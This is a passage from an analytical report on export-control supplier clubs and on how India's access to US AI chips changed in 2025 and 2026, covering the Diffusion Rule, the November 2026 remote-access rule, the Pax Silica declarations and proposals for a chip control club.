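The sales to Pakistan continued. The NSG adopted its full-scope safeguards condition in 1992 but exempted agreements that suppliers had already made. For states that accepted the guidelines later, as China did, the exemption covers agreements they made before accepting. The rule is reasonable, since few exporters would join a club that required them to break existing contracts. But it also gives a new member a reason to describe later sales as part of an earlier agreement.

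Hibbs reports China's claim that all its agreements with Pakistan predate 1992, which would make them older than both the condition and China's own membership. Many other members have objected. In 2010 the United States held that the exemption covered only the specific projects China had identified when it joined, and that anything further needed the group's consent.

The objectors seem to have the stronger case. China's best argument is that a broad cooperation agreement can cover reactors nobody has yet designed, but taken literally, that would exempt sales to Pakistan forever and leave little of the rule China accepted in 2004. Two of the reactors, near Karachi, began operating in 2021 and 2022 and use a design China developed in the 2010s, so it is hard to believe that a contract for them existed before 1992 in any ordinary sense.

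They have been able to do little about it, because the NSG has no body to rule on such a claim and China can block any decision against itself. China also used its seat to hold up India's application.

Keeping China out would not necessarily have stopped the reactors. Outside the NSG, China could have sold them without justifying the sales, and it might also have sold enrichment plants or supplied other countries. Because China joined, the other members at least have a rule to cite against it. But they could have secured more in 2004 by agreeing in writing which Pakistani projects were exempt and publishing the list.

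China remains ambivalent about the clubs. At the United Nations it has accused them of restricting developing countries' peaceful trade, but it belongs to one of them, the NSG, and stressed its active part there in a policy paper at the end of 2025. SIPRI suggests that members of the other three clubs could review China's old applications, as a small step towards persuading it to relax the sweeping export controls it has imposed on critical minerals since 2023. The risk is that China would gain a veto in two clubs that Russia already obstructs, and in the Australia Group, which has so far avoided such obstruction.

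### Concessions before entry and promises after it

| State | Club and year | What it conceded | What it kept | Sponsor | Conduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | MTCR, 1993 | The Condor II missile and most of its parts | A civilian space agency | United States | No active ballistic missile programme; has chaired the NSG |
| South Africa | MTCR, 1995 | Its missile and space launcher programmes | Access to foreign launch vehicles | United States | Launched its first satellite on an American rocket |
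| Brazil | MTCR, 1995 | The SS missiles and military control of its space programme | Its space launcher | United States | Joined the NPT in 1998; chaired the MTCR and the NSG |
| South Korea | MTCR, 2001 | A ceiling of 300 km on its missiles | Civilian rockets of any range | United States | Ceiling raised in 2012 and dropped in 2021 |
| Russia | Wassenaar, 1996 | A promise to end arms sales to Iran | Orders already signed | United States | Missed the deadline and withdrew in 2000; has blocked list changes since 2022 |
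| China | NSG, 2004 | A promise to apply the guidelines to new exports | Agreements it called older | No single sponsor | Went on supplying reactors to Pakistan over members' objections |

Most of the states that gave up a capability before joining have not regained it. Argentina did not rebuild the Condor missile, and South Africa had its first satellite launched abroad. Russia and China were expected to meet their commitments after joining, and both disappointed the members who had relied on those commitments. South Korea falls in between because it accepted a ceiling on its missiles before joining, but its sponsor, the United States, later agreed to lift that ceiling.

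The two groups of states differ in more than timing, so comparing them does not by itself show that a club should require every concession before admission. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had all replaced military or white-minority rule with elected governments by the time they joined, and Brazil's new leaders had their own reasons to take the space programme from the armed forces. These three might have given up their missiles without any offer of membership. They also depended on foreign technology and had little power to refuse. Russia and China were nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council, and nobody could have made them dismantle a weapons programme as a condition of membership.

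Six cases are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, especially since four concern a single club and the United States sponsored five. Only Russia made a specific promise with a deadline after its entry, so most of the evidence that such promises fail comes from one country and one agreement.

India, by contrast, kept several of its promises, such as closing the CIRUS reactor, after the 2008 waiver had already given it access to nuclear trade. It still wanted to join the four clubs at the time, whereas Russia wanted nothing more from Wassenaar once it was a member. A country may therefore be more likely to keep a promise due after entry if the club still has something to offer when the promise falls due, such as a licence exception that the club can renew or withdraw.

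## India and AI chips: from restricted buyer to Pax Silica partner, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, American companies could send AI chips to India without the licence they needed for many other countries. Since October 2023, the United States had required that licence for exports to three of its "country groups", including the one for countries it considers a missile concern. The Commerce Department had removed India from that group in 2011 because India was following the MTCR's guidelines as an adherent. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were still in it, so exports to them needed a licence.

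India had a second protection. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists the destinations in the three restricted groups, leaving out any country that also belongs to one of two favoured groups. BIS moved India into one of the favoured groups in 2018, citing its membership of three supplier clubs. Joining those clubs had therefore made AI chips easier for India to buy, but only because the United States chose to consider club membership when drawing up its own country lists.

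### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration limited India's access to advanced AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, tightened controls on these chips and added a control on the weights (the numbers learned in training) of the most capable AI models. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world unless an exception applied. Commentators described the rule as sorting countries into three tiers.

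| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Few limits |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE | Licences up to a national cap |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and other states under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Refusal in nearly all cases |

The cap for a second-tier country such as India was roughly 50,000 of the most advanced chips then on sale, spread over three years. All Indian buyers would share this cap, and once they reached it, BIS would normally refuse further applications. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the cap, which protected universities and small firms.

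A data-centre operator could avoid the cap by meeting American security requirements and gaining approved status. It could then buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years. Large cloud companies from the first tier could also get approval to place up to 7% of their AI computing capacity in any one second-tier country.

The other way to get more chips was for the government to sign an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security, which would double the national cap to about 100,000. This was the part of the rule closest to graduation, because a buying state would adopt the supplier's standards in return for better access. India had made a similar bargain in its 2005 nuclear deal with the United States.

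But a government that signed the agreement would have had no vote on the cap and no say in which chips needed a licence. Signing would also have added only about 50,000 chips for the whole of India, while a single approved operator could buy more than six times as many. An Indian conglomerate planning a large data centre therefore had more reason to seek its own approval than to press New Delhi to sign.

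Membership in the supplier clubs did not determine a country's tier. Poland and Switzerland belong to all four clubs but were in the second tier with India. Taiwan belongs to none but was in the first, presumably because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. Joining the NSG would not have been enough to move India into the first tier.

### Abandoned in May 2025, on the books until November 2026

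Exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days from the rule's publication, to comply, according to BIS (2025). Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to prepare, because the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. Those concerns did last, but days before the deadline BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule. It also promised to formally rescind and replace it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records.

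The formal rescission took another 18 months. Until then, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement, and anyone shipping AI chips to India was relying on the government's word that the requirement would not be enforced. Parts of the rule had also written older BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure whether those parts still applied.

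India's nuclear access has been far more stable than its access to AI chips, because the NSG can withdraw the 2008 waiver only by consensus. One American administration set India's chip cap and the next dropped it within four months, and neither needed another government's agreement. Dropping the cap favoured India, but the next change might not.

The Trump administration then negotiated with individual buyers. Trump visited the Gulf the week BIS abandoned the rule, and the United States and the UAE announced a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE reportedly stood to receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed it over three years. In return, it promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and to bring its rules against diversion closer to American ones. In November 2025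 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

The UAE belongs to no supplier club. It got its chips by offering investment and security promises to the one government that licensed them, and no other supplier state had to agree. A poorer country would find it hard to copy this, because the UAE mainly offered money.

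In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have restored worldwide licensing for AI chip exports. It reportedly tied the largest orders to investment in the United States or to assurances from the buyer's government, much as the Gulf deals had. The department withdrew the draft in March.

### The rule in force in December 2026

In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded and replaced the Diffusion Rule, which it notes "has never been enforced". The Trump administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence", so that term appears throughout the new rule and in that month's diplomatic texts.

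BIS was mainly trying to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. It had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Data centres outside China could therefore lawfully serve Chinese customers. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across South-East Asia.

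Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a data centre in Mumbai plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, an exporter who knows of the plan must get a licence before shipping them. If the data centre takes on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive, its operator needs the licence instead. The operator doesn't need a licence to rent the same chips to an Indian-owned start-up.

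BIS also imposed a licence requirement on Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. In Singapore, Amazon and Microsoft can therefore keep importing chips without a licence, while local data-centre companies must apply for one. The rule came into force on 19 November. Garekar reports that it takes effect after 90 days, but Morrison Foerster explains that this period is for data centres that already serve Chinese customers and want to continue.

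India is not one of the five, and BIS restored the older licence requirement only for the restricted country groups. Under the text of the rule, India therefore has no cap and no general licence requirement for AI chips, as was the case before January 2025.

This position is less secure than it looks, because the commerce secretary can add a country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status on countries that "tolerate evasion". India's known weak point is Shreya Life Sciences' sale of AI servers to Russia. The government said at the time that Indian companies had broken no Indian law, but that defence would not help much under the new rule, because the United States is now asking whether a country tolerates evasion of American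 law.

BIS has not explained why it left India out. The most likely reason is that the data centres serving Chinese companies were mostly in South-East Asia, though this doesn't explain why Brazil was included. Brazil belongs to both the MTCR and the NSG, so its inclusion also weakens the idea that club membership protects a buyer.

Patrika (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, suggests that India could become a global data-centre hub as chip supplies to South-East Asia tighten, and points to large projects by Reliance, Adani and Tata. If that happens, Chinese companies looking for computing power may also turn to India, which would then face the suspicion that Singapore faces now.

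### India signs the Pax Silica Declaration

While the Commerce Department was revising its rules, the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) lists seven first signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

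India was not initially part of Pax Silica. Commentators worried that it had missed a chance to shape semiconductor supply chains, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica*, an analysis from the think tank Carnegie India (Bhandari, 2026). In January 2026 the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, announced that India would be invited. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said at the Hudson Institute that Qatar and the UAE had just joined and that India would follow the next month. India signed in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, the last day of an international AI summit it was hosting.

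India's entry to Pax Silica took about two months. Its entry to the MTCR took a year from its application, and it had to rewrite its national control list before it could join Wassenaar. Pax Silica required no such preparation, for reasons evident in its text.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and consists mostly of shared beliefs and intentions. It does not mention China, exports or licences, and it uses the word "semiconductors" once. Signatories "encourage efforts" to work together on parts of the technology supply chain, such as software, computing, minerals and energy. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and intend to build trusted data centres and networks.

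Two sentences matter for chips. In the first, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" covering the full range of AI technology. This is the closest the text comes to promising supply, but it commits them only to try, and it does not define a trusted partner. In the second, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on protecting sensitive technology, which leaves each government with its own policy. Signing this did not require India to change how it treats Russia or the United States to change how it licenses chips.

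Bhandari reads the first sentence as a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, because the United States went from restricting India's access to offering the full range of its technology. Bhandari adds that the offer has no licensing requirements attached "yet". That qualification is sensible, since the Commerce Department was considering worldwide licensing that same season. But the United States had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule nine months before India signed, so Pax Silica cannot have been the reason for the reversal.

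India seems to have wanted more than chip licences. Bhandari notes that India's AI companies depend on American processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that their main constraint is a shortage of computing power. But Indian companies may prefer cheap hardware from Chinese vendors, and Bhandari expects New Delhi to keep hedging against depending too much on American technology. If India shuts Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, it will probably do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei in telecommunications.

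When India signed, Helberg said that the partners were saying "no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). He was presumably referring to China, which has restricted its exports of critical minerals. Bhandari is also concerned about dependence on the United States. The declaration does not give India the assurances it would need that the United States will not arbitrarily withdraw its technology once India has come to rely on it.

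### The June enlargement and the August letter

Nine new parties signed the Pax Silica declaration at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026), or ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU, and in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) it said it expected better coordination among trusted partners and new opportunities for European business.

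Sources disagree about how many members Pax Silica has. ITIF put the total at 25 by August, while Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. They also disagree about the number of founders. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven, and ITIF gives seven. Some of the difference probably comes from governments that attended the first meeting and signed later or not at all. A supplier club needs a clearer membership list than this, because its members need to know who has a vote and who should receive a denial notice.

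In June, 35 countries also signed an AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to favour growth over strict regulation of AI. The statement has no more legal force than the declaration, but two months later it became the basis for a much larger demand.

On 14 August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to those 35 countries. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the draft as saying that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and a rival AI framework led by China. The draft states that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Kazakhstan had prompted the letter by joining Pax Silica in June and then the Chinese framework. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change.

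No supplier club has a condition like this. Russia belongs to three of them and China to one, and India joined three while buying Russian weapons and developing a missile with Russia. Unlike the clubs' rules on exports, the letter's condition concerns which side a member is on. It would suit India very badly, since India has spent decades avoiding exclusive alignments.

The State Department may have had a practical reason to insist. Kazakhstan has minerals that chipmakers need, and a coalition meant to reduce dependence on China gains little from a supplier that has promised cooperation to both sides. But the declaration contains no rule against joining other groups, so a government that signed in February or June could fairly reply that Washington was adding a condition after it had signed.

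### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a Pax Silica meeting in San Francisco. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The fullest account is Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), a news agency report based on the State Department's announcement.

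The signatories agreed on how to identify two kinds of assets to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a serious military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that run them. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect both.

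They plan to set up five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in major industries
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The shared definition of sensitive technology is the first part of Pax Silica that resembles the work of a supplier club. The clubs also began with a shared concern, which they turned into a list. But a customs officer cannot apply a definition this broad. Wassenaar's entry for converter chips gives speeds and precision that an exporter can check against a data sheet, while "knowledge" that could create "undue economic leverage" might cover much of a modern economy. The security group or the supply chain group could narrow the definition if the members want to.

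A common list from these ten would still have large gaps. Neither Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, nor the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, is among the signatories. The EU, which signed in June, is also missing from the ten. India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE matter to the AI chip trade mainly as buyers or transit points. Pax Silica brings buyers and suppliers together, which none of the supplier clubs set out to do, but it lacks some of the suppliers whose agreement would matter most.

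### How Pax Silica differs from a supplier club

| Feature | In a supplier club | In Pax Silica, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | Agreed item by item | None announced; ten members share a broad definition |
| Licensing guidelines | Published | None announced; each government enforces its own policies |
| Denial notices | Members report refusals | None announced |
| Decision rule | Consensus | None announced; members sign the texts they choose |
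| Admission | Published factors or criteria; any member can block | No published criteria; the United States invites |
| Other groups | No restriction | A draft American letter told countries to choose |

These differences are partly deliberate. Bean, who writes for the American branch of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes a hub-and-spoke model in which the United States combines a general declaration with separate agreements with each partner. This lets Washington use each partner's strengths, whether in minerals, manufacturing or skilled workers. Bean thinks this makes Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind. Pax Silica also avoids the vetoes that have paralysed Wassenaar. When only ten members were ready to sign the San Francisco text, they signed it without the others.

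That flexibility leaves decisions to the United States, as the hub. India can block a change to the control list in a supplier club, but if it declines to sign a Pax Silica agreement, the others will carry on without it.

Bean notes that critics commonly fault Pax Silica for being non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and for leaving out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He also concedes that it has produced few tangible results. Those he mentions mostly concern investment and logistics, such as a training programme with Stanford University and a proposed fund with Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati investors.

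The project closest to export control is a shipping platform called Pax Pass. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Helberg promised that such a system would speed up trade between trusted partners through pre-approved processing and cargo verification. The pilot is in Panama, and a second phase would include India. Bean suggests that tracking cargo in real time could help enforce controls on AI chips. It might, but only if tracking continues after delivery, because the servers that went to Russia through India had first reached an Indian buyer, apparently through an ordinary sale.

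European critics worry more about bargaining power. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, argues that a fragmented Europe is easier for Washington to manage and that the lack of a coherent European semiconductor policy weakens its position. India's position is similar but worse, because Europe has ASML, while India makes neither advanced AI chips nor the machines that produce them. Bhandari finds that India does only modestly in nearly every layer of AI technology, with some strength in supporting equipment such as backup power supplies. India could offer to limit sales of nuclear technology it already knew how to make, but it has little chip technology of its own to withhold. It can still stop chips made elsewhere from passing through the country.

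### What India promised and what it received

India's promises under Pax Silica are so general that they would be hard to break. It agreed to cooperate, to value trusted supply chains and, in November, to support stronger enforcement of national policies. The texts set no deadlines and provide for no inspections, so these commitments can't be listed with dates, as those in the 2005 nuclear deal can. India has not publicly agreed to report chip sales, track servers after import or adopt American restrictions on Russia.

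India received about as much as it gave. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026), an Indian business site's account of the San Francisco text, notes that the declaration includes no investment for India, no manufacturing contract and no automatic access to controlled technology. India did gain a place in the working groups, where it may be able to shape common standards before they are settled. It was also one of only ten governments at the San Francisco meeting, after being absent from the first meeting eleven months earlier.

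None of this gives India a say over an American licence decision. The clearest evidence is the case of Singapore, a founding signatory that also signed in San Francisco. BIS (2026) dated its announcement of the new chip rule 15 November, the day of the San Francisco signing, and filed the text the next day. Singapore learned that the United States considered it a diversion risk within about a day of affirming that safeguarding technology was a "shared endeavour".

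The two decisions came from different parts of the American government. The State Department runs Pax Silica. In announcing the chip rule, BIS wrote that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. BIS did not mention the State Department. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Because the commerce secretary may consult the national security adviser instead of the secretary of state, the Commerce Department could add another Pax Silica partner to the list without asking the State Department officials who recruited it.

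A coalition for trusted supply chains has good reason to act against diversion, even by companies in a member country, so defenders of Pax Silica could fairly argue for controls on Singapore. That argument does not explain why the partners had no visible part in designing the controls, or why American companies in Singapore are exempt while Singaporean ones are not.

Singapore responded by negotiating directly with Washington. Its ministries said they were discussing "trusted access for Singapore companies" with American officials. The government said in a statement that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong then offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips (Tham 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks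 on AI chip use*).

Wong's offer is more concrete than anything in either Pax Silica text, and Singapore made it only after losing easy access. India still has that access and has made no comparable offer in public. If the Indian government objects to the November rule, it can send BIS a comment by 19 January 2027 through the same process open to any company or private citizen.

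## Could importing states graduate into a chip supplier club?

The United States licenses AI chips under its own law, and no supplier club sets the terms for selling them to other countries. If chip suppliers formed one, an importer's chances of joining would probably depend on the same four things as in the older clubs: a powerful sponsor, a record of following the rules, something the members want, and the attitude of whoever can block the bid.

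| Bid | Main sponsor | Practice before the decision | What members wanted | Known blockers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, MTCR | United States | Handed over most of the Condor missile | An end to the project | None | Joined 1993 |
| Brazil, MTCR | United States | Followed the guidelines for about 20 months | An end to the SS missiles | None | Joined 1995 |
| South Africa, MTCR | United States | Began ending its launcher programme | An end to its large rockets | None | Joined 1995 |
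| South Korea, MTCR | United States | Limited its missile range from 1979 | A continued ceiling | None | Joined 2001 |
| Russia, Wassenaar | United States | Mostly promises | Restraint in arms sales | None | Joined 1996 |
| China, NSG | No single sponsor | Mostly promises | Restraint in reactor sales | None | Joined 2004 |
| China, MTCR | No single sponsor | Promised to follow the guidelines, but kept exporting | An end to missile sales | Members who doubted its exports | Refused 2004 |
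| India, MTCR | United States | Adherent for almost eight years | Restraint in missile exports | Italy, until 2016 | Joined 2016 |
| India, Wassenaar and Australia Group | Several, including the United States and France | Matched the control lists in 2017 | Controls on a growing industry | None | Joined 2017 and 2018 |
| India, NSG | United States | Followed the guidelines from 2008 | Little that it had not already promised | China, with others hesitant | Still outside |

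The United States sponsored almost every successful bid, but this is weak evidence that sponsorship secures admission, because the United States belonged to all four clubs and could have blocked any candidate it opposed. Its sponsorship mattered mainly because American diplomats then lobbied other governments, and that lobbying failed at the NSG in 2016.

A good record predicts admission less well. Russia joined Wassenaar on promises it was to fulfill later, while Estonia and Latvia have pledged to follow the MTCR's guidelines but remain outside the group because Russia objected. Good practice helps friendly governments argue for a candidate but does little to persuade a hostile one.

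Most of the states that joined had weapons or exports that the members wanted to restrain. The order of the bargain also mattered, because India gave its main nuclear commitments in return for the 2008 waiver and had little left to offer when it applied to the NSG eight years later. An importer that concedes everything for better access to chips could also have little left to offer when it asks for a vote.

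### What a chip importer can offer

When India applied to the clubs, it had reactors, long-range missiles and companies that could have exported parts for them. A country that imports all its AI chips makes none that it could withhold from others. That would count against it under the MTCR's approach, because members consider whether a candidate can make or export the items they control.

But an importer can pass chips on. The NSG's membership factors cover states that handle listed items in transit, and the Australia Group's criteria cover states that tranship them. By these standards, Singapore, Malaysia, the UAE and India could all count as chip suppliers, although none makes the most advanced AI chips.

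Control over re-exports is probably the most valuable thing these countries could offer, because other suppliers have no substitute for a local customs service that checks outgoing shipments. The United States could sanction Shreya Life Sciences after it had sent more than 1,000 AI servers to Russia, but only Indian officials could have stopped the servers from leaving India.

After the chips are installed, a host government can also inspect data centres, require operators to identify the customers who rent computing power, and demand company records that a foreign exporter never sees. The American rule of November 2026 depends heavily on what exporters and operators know about those customers, so these measures would make the rule easier to enforce.

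Washington has considered demanding such help instead of bargaining for it. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes leaked details of the chip rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March. Orders for fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 processors would have faced lighter treatment. Larger projects would probably have needed American approval before applying for a licence, and buyers would have had to disclose what a data centre was for and who would rent its capacity. The conditions on investment and government assurances would have applied to any single buyer of more than 200,000 processors.

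The Fudan analysis objects that American officials could then have inspected servers and read operating logs in other countries, effectively making a data centre a US "enclave". Some of this is the analysts' inference from existing American practice, since the Commerce Department never published the draft. The objection is still serious for any government that wants to control its own infrastructure. A club could partly address it by agreeing on a security standard and letting the host's inspectors, or a joint team, check compliance. None of the four existing clubs has inspectors, so the closest model is the IAEA.

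Some importers have assets outside the chip trade. The Atlantic Council says India contributes engineers and growing mineral-processing capacity, while the UAE and Qatar contribute energy and capital. It also warns that Australia and India alone cannot meet Pax Silica's need for critical minerals, which gives mineral producers outside the coalition some bargaining power. But a mining country may care more about refining its own ore than about who can buy processors, so the Atlantic Council proposes a fund to build refineries in such countries.

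So far these assets have brought importing states licences, investment and invitations, but no votes. The UAE removed Huawei equipment and promised about $1.4 trillion of investment in American energy and AI over a decade, according to the Fudan analysis, and received permission to buy chips. After the United States restricted its access to chips, Singapore offered to help check how companies use them. In both cases, Washington got or was offered what it wanted without giving the other state a say in its decisions.

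An importer has a better claim to a vote when suppliers need its help continuously and cannot easily buy or compel that help. Controlling re-exports and checking customers come closest to this kind of help. A country can pass the required law under pressure and then enforce it slowly, and a foreign government would struggle to prove that the slowness was deliberate.

### Chinese chips as an alternative

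An importer has more bargaining power if it can buy chips elsewhere. China, the obvious alternative, is also becoming a supplier that controls its exports.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). They were part of a draft covering 40 technologies, which would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26 (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft includes chip design and large computing clusters (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). It covers the transfer of technology, not the sale of finished chips.

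Suppose an Indonesian company wants to use a Chinese AI model that contains restricted technology. It could use the model through a website or an app, because the draft exempts online access. The developer might need a licence to install the model on servers in Jakarta for the company. Technology already public, such as an openly released model, would be exempt. The commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

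Beijing would therefore let foreigners use much of China's AI while keeping more control over the technology behind it. The process need not be slow. According to a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them overseas. These two prominent companies may not be typical. Importers also have no more say over Beijing's list than over Washington's.

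How many chips China can spare for export also matters. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes how Chinese companies stockpiled older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and now pass each wafer through them several times to make more advanced chips. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, therefore overstated China's dependence when he said that it "can't make their own chips" without American and allied tools, after the committee approved a bill on chipmaking equipment in April (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). But controls on equipment can still limit how many chips China makes, and so how many it could offer to India or Indonesia.

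Switching would also require many developers to adapt software they wrote for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. An importer might win an American licence by threatening to buy from China, but the same threat would make it look less like-minded to a club led by the United States. India joined three clubs while buying Russian weapons, but Russia belonged to two of them, whereas China would probably be the main target of a chip club.

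The practical reason for admitting a former target has been that it can make controlled goods and sell them to buyers whom members refuse. In AI chips, China fits that description much better than India does. Admitting China would give it a veto over controls aimed mainly at itself, but leaving it out would let it undercut the members. Admitting Indian or Emirati officials would help members stop diversion, but the club would still face this problem with China.

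### Proposals for a chip control club

Wassenaar would be the natural forum for chip controls, but it has fallen short, only partly because of Russia's obstruction. A month before Russia invaded Ukraine, America's chip industry association, SIA (2022), already expected most members to refuse controls aimed at a particular country's chip industry, because they thought Wassenaar's mandate covered only items with a material link to weapons or conventional military use.

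In May 2022, Wolf and Weinstein proposed a fifth club for what they called "techno-democracies". It would control items that the existing clubs could not, either because Russia blocked the controls or because the controls served a new purpose, such as limiting China's dominance of key technologies or preventing human rights abuses. They wanted the four older clubs to continue alongside it.

Their conditions for entry concerned a state's law and administration. A member would need legal power to control goods outside the existing lists and to target particular countries, including China and Russia. It would also need to spend more on enforcement, align its licensing with that of other members and pursue the club's aims in good faith. In return, members would remove most export-control barriers to trade among themselves, and the United States would exempt members' exports from most of the controls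 it applies beyond its borders.

Those conditions do not require a member to make chips, so an importer could meet them by changing its law and hiring enough officials. But the proposal would still exclude the importers that matter most to the chip trade. Wolf and Weinstein suggested that the founders begin by writing down the controls they had already imposed on Russia. India had imposed none and still has not, so it would have failed at this first step. The Gulf monarchies would be excluded because they are not democracies.

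Later proposals are narrower. *Adopt a treaty for semiconductor export control*, a 2024 opinion piece in C4ISRNET, called for a treaty on advanced chips among key allies. In July 2026, Just Security suggested a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking equipment, named after Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor. Its members would be the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which are suppliers. They would control equipment first and later the rest of the chip supply chain.

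A supplier club makes sense for chipmaking equipment because few companies make the most advanced machines, and buyers rely on those companies for parts and servicing. A handful of governments can therefore enforce most of the controls. Chips are harder to control because a buyer can resell servers, which will work for the new owner without the manufacturer's help. If CoCom 2.0 expanded to cover chips, it would need the cooperation of countries that its proposed membership leaves out.

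The proposal does include incentives. The STRIDE Act, a bill the House committee approved in April, would require the State Department to coordinate chip controls with allies. Just Security also points to the American trade agreement with Taiwan, which gives Taiwan better trading terms and requires it to add the American "foreign direct product rule" to its own regulations. That rule extends American controls to certain foreign goods made with American technology. Adopting rules written by Washington in exchange for market access is closer to adherence than to membership.

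### Pressing allies instead: the MATCH Act

Congress is meanwhile considering a bill to align allies' technology controls without admitting them to a supplier club. Four senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April, and the House committee approved its own version on 22 April. The bill covers chipmaking equipment, not AI chips themselves.

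If the committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), became law on 1 January 2027, American agencies would immediately begin talks with every "allied supplier country". The term covers any country that makes key equipment and is not a "country of concern" such as China or Russia. By the start of April, the agencies would have to identify the most important equipment and Chinese factories. By late August, they would have to certify to Congress that all the allies had adopted equivalent controls, or list those that had not.

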